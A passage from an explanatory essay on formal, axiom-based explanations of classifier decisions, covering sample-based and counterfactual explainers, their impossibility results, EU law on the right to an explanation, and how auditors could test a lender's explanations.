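The coverage variant did very well on two datasets but worse than the most-arguments variant on the other three, probably because of ties like those above. Its best result was on the reoffending data, where conflict-free reasons were rarest. So the number of conflicts is a poor predictor of how many decisions a coherent explainer can explain.

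The figures of 40% to 60% for the most-arguments variant may combine unequal results for different classes. Reasons for the same class never attack each other, so the largest extension can easily consist of all the reasons for one class, as it does on the hiking days. On lending data, the variant could then explain the decision for every accepted applicant but for no one who was refused. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier do not report the results by class.

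These methods may also be hard to scale, because comparing extensions requires the full list of arguments. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) reduces the time for finding one minimal reason in a sample from quadratic to linear in the number of features, but also proves that the number of such reasons can grow exponentially. Suppose 50 sampled cases of the other class each differ from the explained instance in exactly two features, and no two cases differ from it in the same feature. A minimal reason then needs one feature from each pair, so a single decision has 2⁵⁰ minimal reasons, more than a quadrillion.

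### Adding literals until the explanations agree

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prefer to keep Success and Coherence and accept longer explanations, partly on legal grounds. Their central notion is the envelope, a set of reasons that all hold throughout the sample, never conflict with each other, and together cover every sampled instance. They prove that an explainer satisfies Feasibility, Success and Coherence if and only if its explanations always form an envelope.

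Every sample has at least one envelope, the set of sampled instances itself. Any two different instances differ on some feature, so explanations that list every feature never conflict. An explanation that repeats the whole application is useless to the applicant, but it proves that a coherent explainer exists.

Removing the conflict often takes much less. In the three-instance sample from the impossibility proof, {g=1} and {f=1} conflict because both fit (1,1). The explainer can remove the conflict by keeping {g=1} for the first instance and using {f=1, g=0} for the second. It could equally keep {f=1} and lengthen the other explanation, and nothing in the sample favours either choice.

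Instead of choosing between conflicting reasons, the irrefutable explainer drops any reason that conflicts with another that holds in the sample. The most cautious argumentation-based explainer follows the same rule but considers only minimal reasons. The irrefutable explainer also considers longer ones, so at least one reason is always left, even if it is only the complete instance. On the three-instance sample, it drops both {g=1} and {f=1} and returns complete instances.

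The rule gives better results on the hiking days. It allows "no vacation and a meeting" as an explanation of every day without a hike, which holds whether the classifier uses vacations or meetings. It does not yet allow "vacation and no meeting" for the hikes, because that conflicts with "concert and no exhibition", so day 2 needs a third literal, such as "no concert". Once Amgoud's eighth day disproves "concert and no exhibition", the rule allows "vacation and no meeting" for every hike, which shows that more data can shorten an irrefutable explanation.

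Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui's larger example is a well-known dataset of 101 zoo animals, with 16 features and seven classes such as mammal, bird and reptile. "Gives milk" is a minimal sufficient reason for calling the antelope a mammal, and "has feathers" is one for calling the crow a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but the feature space includes inputs that do, so the two reasons conflict. The irrefutable explanation they found for the antelope has 14 literals. They include that it gives milk, that it has hair, four legs and a tail, that it neither flies nor lays eggs, and that it is not venomous. Removing any literal would create a conflict, although another irrefutable explanation might be shorter.

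The definition makes such explanations long. If no sampled animal outside the birds shares all the crow's features other than whether it gives milk, those features are a reason for "bird", and they conflict with "gives milk" as a reason for "mammal". A reason for "mammal" is therefore accepted only if every non-mammal has a counterpart in a different class that differs from it only in features the reason mentions. Sixteen yes-or-no features allow 65,536 combinations, and 101 animals include few such counterparts, so the reason has to mention almost every feature. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove that the test is quick, running in polynomial time.

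Anyone who can query the classifier could create the missing twins, although the 2024 paper does not propose this. They would take each non-mammal, change its description so that it gives milk, and run the classifier. Any answer other than "mammal" disproves the reason. If every answer is "mammal", the reason becomes irrefutable in the enlarged sample. For the zoo this takes at most 100 queries. But many of them would describe creatures like a milk-giving crow, for which the classifier's answer may mean little.

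Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui also suggest using known constraints between features. If no animal can both have feathers and give milk, the two short reasons are compatible under Cooper and Amgoud's adjusted version of Coherence. The constraint would have to come from biology, since a sample of 101 animals is not enough to establish it.

### Explaining a substitute

Coherence takes less computation if the explainer describes a different classifier. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui's surrogate explainer builds a simpler classifier that agrees with the original on every sampled instance, then explains each decision by the surrogate's sufficient reasons over the whole feature space. These reasons never conflict, so Coherence holds. A decision tree can always serve as the surrogate, because the sample can be split until the tree gives every instance in it the class the original gave it. Building the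 tree and finding its reasons take polynomial time.

For the zoo, they used ID3, a classic tree-building algorithm, and the resulting tree tests for milk first. The tree's only minimal reason for the antelope is "gives milk", which is one literal, compared with 14 from the irrefutable explainer. Its only minimal reason for the crow is "gives no milk and has feathers".

The conflict disappears because this tree classes any feathered animal that gives milk as a mammal, though no animal in the data supports that. A tree that tested for feathers first would fit the 101 animals equally well, but would explain the crow by "has feathers" and the antelope by "gives milk and has no feathers". Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui acknowledge that the surrogate is "essentially an arbitrary choice" and that its explanations may not hold for the original classifier.

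In an example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, a surrogate tree replaces a true reason with a false one. They fit the tree to seven inputs with four binary features, and it uses only the first feature. Its explanation for the input in which every feature is 1 is {first=1}. But when they reveal the classifier's answers on the other nine possible inputs, three of the eight inputs with first=1 belong to the other class. The tree's explanations also omit {second=1, fourth=1}, which is a sufficient reason both in the sample and in the whole feature space.

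### Keeping short reasons that may conflict

Marques-Silva and colleagues keep Success and Irreducibility instead, and accept that the explanations may conflict. They call reasons from a sample "optimistic" because a larger sample may show that a reason needs more literals. In *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026) continue this work with CovAXp, an algorithm that looks for especially short reasons. They used it to explain random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) on 35 datasets, with samples of up to 10,000 cases.

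CovAXp's explanations had 2.48 literals on average, close to the shortest possible average of 2.36, and none took much more than a second to compute. No sampled case fitted one of these explanations but received a different prediction, whereas 256 of the explanations from Anchors had at least one such exception.

CovAXp's perfect score follows from how it builds explanations and doesn't cover cases outside the sample. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues do not measure how often explanations of different predictions conflict. On average, each explanation fitted only 13% of the sampled cases with the same prediction, so explaining all the decisions would take many different reasons, which creates many opportunities for conflict.

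### Coherent explanations can all be false

An explainer can be coherent and still wrong, like the one that explains every hike by "vacation" when the classifier uses only meetings. Irrefutable explanations can be false too. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui give an example with two features and only two sampled instances:

| f₁ | f₂ | Class | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
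| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Instances outside the sample can still refute an irrefutable explanation. The irrefutable explainer gives {f₂=0} as a reason for class 0 and {f₂=1} as a reason for class 1. These reasons never conflict, but the instance (1,0) disproves the first and (1,1) disproves the second. Both sampled instances have f₁=0, so the sample contains no evidence that f₁ matters.

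An irrefutable explanation can also be withdrawn without being refuted. Suppose the sample contains (0,0) in class 0 and (1,0) in class 1, so that {f₁=0} is an irrefutable reason for class 0. Adding (1,1), also in class 1, is consistent with f₁ deciding the class, but it also makes {f₂=1} a reason for class 1. That conflicts with {f₁=0}, so the explainer withdraws {f₁=0}. If the one remaining input, (0,1), turns out to be in class 0, then the withdrawn reason was true and {f₂=1} was false.

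This affects the 2023 experiments, in which Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier use the share of reasons without an attacker to measure how many are correct. In the example just given, the enlarged sample has three minimal reasons: {f₁=0}, {f₁=1} and {f₂=1}. Only {f₁=1} has no attacker, but {f₁=0} is also true, so the measure gives one third when the right answer is two thirds. In the example in the table, it gives 100% when the right answer is zero. The measure can therefore be too low or too high. Every conflict involves at least one false reason, so the experiments do show that false reasons arose on all five datasets, but not how many. The researchers had built the whole feature spaces, so they could have counted the false reasons directly.

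Another theorem in the 2024 paper shows what Coherence guarantees. For any envelope, there is a classifier that agrees with the original on every sampled instance and for which every explanation in the envelope is true. Conflicting explanations cannot all be true of the same classifier. So a coherent set of explanations is one that could be true, given the sample, but the classifier that makes it true may not be the one that made the decisions.

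The argumentation-based explainers have the same problem. True reasons never attack each other, so at least one stable extension contains every true reason among the candidates. But one cannot tell from the sample which extension that is, and it may also contain false reasons.

A sample alone can prove a reason only if it contains every possible instance that fits the reason. With 100 binary features and 10,000 sampled cases, a reason proved this way must fix at least 87 features, because leaving 14 free would require 16,384 cases. Proving a shorter reason requires more information about the classifier, such as its internal structure or a guarantee that a higher income never counts against an applicant.

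## What can be told to the people affected and to auditors

Someone who is refused a loan or a college place may care less about why than about what would have changed the decision. Counterfactual explanations describe such changes. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of Alice, who earns $20,000 and does not qualify for a loan, but would have qualified if she earned $35,000. They cite the psychologist Ruth Byrne, who argues that people affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show them how to get a better outcome.

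The statement about Alice may mean that she would have got the loan on $35,000 with everything else about her unchanged, or that anyone on $35,000 would get it. In a paper at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in May 2026, Amgoud and Cooper use axioms to distinguish five such meanings. They assume that the explainer can consult the whole feature space.

### Five kinds of counterfactual

Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and her favourite activity.

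| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hot** | beach | beach | beach |
| **Mild** | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| **Freezing** | cinema | cinema | mountain |

All the beach decisions fall on hot days, so "hot" is a necessary reason for the beach. If the day is not hot, the decision changes, whatever the friend likes. This is a global necessary reason, because it holds for the whole class.

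Choosing the mountain has no global necessary reason, because mild with climbing and freezing with skiing both lead to it but have no value in common. But on a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, changing either the temperature or the activity alone always changes the decision. "Mild" and "climbing" are therefore local necessary reasons for that decision. They do not combine, because changing both can give freezing and skiing, which also leads to the mountain.

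The decision to go to the cinema on a freezing day with a friend who likes reading has no necessary reason of either kind. It would stay the same if the day were mild, if the friend liked climbing instead, or if the day were mild and she liked skiing. An explainer can still name values that would have changed the decision. One is "hot", since nobody goes to the cinema on a hot day. Another is "skiing", since on a freezing day a friend who likes skiing leads to the mountain. But skiing does not rule out the cinema in general, because the decision on a mild day with the same friend is still the cinema.

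Amgoud and Cooper call such values sufficient reasons. That term usually means values that guarantee the actual decision, but these suffice for a different decision, so "sufficient reason for change" is a clearer name.

Four of the paper's nine axioms are Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Coreness. The other five are new:

- **Equivalence:** instances with the same decision get the same explanations.
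- **Sceptical Validity:** if every value in the explanation changes and the rest of the instance stays the same, the decision changes, whatever the new values are.
- **Novelty:** the explanation contains only values that the instance lacks.
- **Strong Validity:** every instance that contains the explanation gets a different decision.
- **Weak Validity:** putting the explanation's values into the instance, and changing nothing else, changes the decision.

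Small groups of these axioms define the five types. The last two columns give the shortest explanations of each type for two inputs.

| Type | Defining axioms | Hot, climbing (beach) | Freezing, reading (cinema) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | hot | none |
| Local necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | hot | none |
| Global sufficient reason for change | Strong Validity | mild; freezing | hot |
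| Sceptical sufficient reason for change | Novelty, Strong Validity | mild; freezing | hot |
| Credulous sufficient reason for change | Novelty, Weak Validity | mild; freezing | hot; skiing |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that the axioms in each of seven sets cannot all be satisfied together. The example of the freezing day with the reader is enough to prove this for Feasibility, Sceptical Validity and Success. The first two together allow only local necessary reasons, and this input has none, so Success fails.

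Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Equivalence also conflict. The cases "freezing, climbing" and "mild, reading" both lead to the cinema but have no value in common, so no non-empty explanation can be part of both. Likewise, a lender cannot always give all refused applicants the same reason if it must come from each person's file.

Success, Novelty and Strong Validity also conflict. Suppose a lender accepts only people with a high income and no debts, and refuses a woman with a high income and debts. "No debts" would have changed her result, but it does not guarantee acceptance, since the lender also refuses people with no debts and a low income. Only "high income and no debts" guarantees it, and Novelty excludes that explanation because she already has a high income.

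### Which kind people get, and which they would want

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing counterfactual explainers return credulous reasons, the weakest type. This includes the method Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 with European data protection law in mind. The explainers differ mainly in how they rank the candidates, with some favoring the fewest changed features and others the smallest distance from the original input.

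A weak reason can still be true. "No debts" is true of the applicant above and is what she needs to know, but it depends on the rest of her file staying as it was. If she takes two years to pay off her debts and loses income in the meantime, the advice may fail. A sceptical reason would still hold after that change, although no type of reason holds once the lender replaces the model.

Credulous reasons can also come from a sample without any risk of error, an advantage that Amgoud and Cooper do not discuss. If the records contain one accepted applicant, the differences between her and a refused applicant are a true counterfactual, because the classifier is known to have accepted her. More data can reveal a shorter counterfactual but cannot refute this one, whereas a reason for the decision itself may prove wrong as the sample grows.

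Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, seem to suit people better than sufficient ones. For example, "not hot" covers both mild and freezing, so one short explanation replaces two. They base this conclusion on psychological research showing that people prefer short explanations, not on a test with users.

The conclusion is doubtful for decisions like Alice's. For "an income of $20,000" to be a necessary reason for her refusal, every other income would have to change the decision, including $10,000. No sensible lender would reverse a refusal because the applicant earned less. The problem goes away if the lender records income only as above or below $35,000, but then whether the explanation exists depends on the choice of categories. People can also learn from a necessary reason what to change, but not what to change it to. This hardly matters when the only outcomes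 are refusal and acceptance, but if the lender can also accept at a very high interest rate, a different decision may not be a better one.

### The legal argument for longer explanations

Under the impossibility theorem for samples, no explainer can satisfy Success, Coherence and Irreducibility together. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui give up Irreducibility, partly on legal grounds. They argue that an explainer must keep Success because legislators have given people a right to an explanation, and that it should keep Coherence because explanations should not be erroneous. People must therefore accept explanations that contain unnecessary information.

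European law now provides some detail to test this against. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the EU's top court what the company had to do in practice.

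The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its judgment in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation".

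Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a general law on artificial intelligence, also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, but applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, points out that systems that assess creditworthiness are high-risk.

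*Article 86* was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026 according to Fazlioglu, did not change the Act's general start date. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that it postpones some obligations and some categories of system. Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can already rely on it. The GDPR right does not depend on the Act's start date.

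Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui are right that the law requires explanations, but Article 86 covers only decisions that people consider harmful, whereas Success covers every decision. A lender with two outcomes could therefore explain only its refusals. Those explanations could all be short without violating Coherence, because there would be no explanations of acceptances for them to contradict, but they could still be false. The GDPR right is probably wider, since an accepted customer can also ask how a company used her data.

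The law's standard of correctness is stricter than Coherence. The Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", but a surrogate explainer describes a classifier that did not make the decision. A company that used one to explain its decisions would probably not meet this requirement, although the Court did not consider surrogate explainers.

Giving up Irreducibility is the weakest part of the argument, because the Court also asks for concision. The 14-feature explanation of why an antelope is a mammal would be hard to call concise. So the law seems to require all three conflicting properties: an explanation must exist, be correct and be short.

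The theorem does not imply that the law demands the impossible. Irreducibility prohibits even one unnecessary literal, but no judge would object to an explanation that used three literals where two would do. The theorem also concerns methods that must work for every classifier and every sample, while a court looks at one company's explanation of one decision. And a company that runs its own model can query or inspect it, so it doesn't have to rely on a sample.

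The Court's remark about different data also suggests a way around the conflict. Success, Novelty and Weak Validity are compatible, so a true counterfactual always exists, and it is often short. A counterfactual alone will not satisfy the judgment, because the person must also learn which data the company used and how. But a company that cannot find a short, reliable reason for a refusal can at least truthfully say what would have reversed it.

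### What an auditor could test

The tests described here are inferences from Amgoud's papers, which do not set out a method of auditing. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier say that end users, in fields such as healthcare and banking, need explanations of as many individual decisions as possible, while the people who design a classifier need explanations of as many classes as possible to understand how the model behaves overall. In their 2022 talk, Amgoud and Lorini list fairness, privacy and trust as the purposes of explanation.

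One test follows directly from Coherence. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier imagine a bank that explains an acceptance by "aged 45 or under" and a refusal by "salary of 50K or less". A 30-year-old who earns 40K fits both explanations, so at least one of them is false. An auditor could use this as follows:

1. Collect the explanations that the bank gave for acceptances and refusals.
2. Look for pairs that do not disagree on any feature.
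3. Build an applicant who fits both explanations, with realistic values for everything else.
4. Run the bank's model on that applicant.

Whichever decision the model makes about the applicant, the explanation of the opposite decision is false. Repeating the query with different values for the remaining features may show that both explanations are false. An auditor can easily compare the explanations without access to the model's internals.

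The test is fair only if the bank presented its explanations as holding without exception, the invented applicant could exist, and the same version of the model made both decisions. The auditor also needs explanations of acceptances. A bank that explains only refusals will not have these, so a regulator would have to require them.

A bank's explanations could be consistent with each other and still be false, so an auditor should also test each one separately. The auditor can do this by generating realistic applicants who fit the explanation and checking that they all get the stated decision. If an explanation fails for 1% of such applicants, testing 300 of them at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one counterexample. Rarer failures take more tests to find, and no practical number of tests can prove that an explanation never fails.

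Counterfactuals are easier to check. Amgoud and Cooper prove that verifying a credulous reason is fast, since it takes a single run of the model on the changed input. Verifying that a reason works for everyone is co-NP-complete in general, and so is verifying that no closer change would have worked. If a bank tells Alice that $35,000 would have been enough, an auditor can confirm it in one query, but confirming that no smaller amount would have been enough may take much more work.

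Trade secrets need not block such checks. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The authority could therefore see more of the model than the applicant does, possibly enough to check whether a reason holds over the whole feature space.

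### Objections

A provider with many true explanations to choose from can pick the least embarrassing, and requiring all of them may produce an unmanageable list. But if changing only an applicant's sex would have reversed her refusal, the provider cannot leave sex out of a true sufficient reason for it. A reason that omits sex would also fit the altered applicant, who gets a different decision, so it would not be sufficient. An auditor can find such cases by changing that one feature and running the model again.

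This does not detect a model that uses a proxy, such as a postcode that reveals ethnicity, or one in which the protected feature matters only in combination with another feature.

A correct explanation does not make a decision fair. The explanation "refused because she is a woman" could be coherent, minimal and true. Formal explanations can supply evidence of unfairness, but somebody has to decide which grounds are acceptable. Amgoud and Cooper mention a definition from the literature under which a counterfactual is fair if it does not refer to protected features. This may be sensible for advice to applicants, who cannot act on such features. But it would be harmful in an audit, because an explainer that removes every mention of sex hides the evidence of discrimination.

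Some would say that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black boxes, and that a lender should use a model simple enough to read. Amgoud's results largely support this. An explainer is more likely to be able to cover the whole feature space of a simple model, and when it does, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility do not conflict. A readable model still needs an explainer, as the college admission rules showed. The stronger guarantees are a good reason to choose a simple model if it predicts nearly as well as a complex one, but a model that predicts much worse gives more people the wrong decision, even if its decisions are perfectly explained.

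The hardest limit to get around is that the theorems cover only classifiers whose features take discrete values, and the 2026 paper requires a finite number of values for each feature. Income and age fit once someone divides them into bands, though the choice of bands affects which explanations exist. Models that generate text fit much less well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-word prompts. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so the model may not be a function from inputs to outputs. Free text is also not divided into classes, so it is unclear when two answers count as different decisions.

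The framework could still apply where a company uses such a model to choose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a claim, and removes the randomness. Suppose the model refuses one claim "because the form was late" and approves another "because the damage was severe". An auditor could then submit a late claim for severe damage. Either decision would refute one of the two explanations if they are read as rules without exceptions. But people rarely intend their own reasons that strictly, and the explanations given by a model trained on their writing may not be strict rules either.
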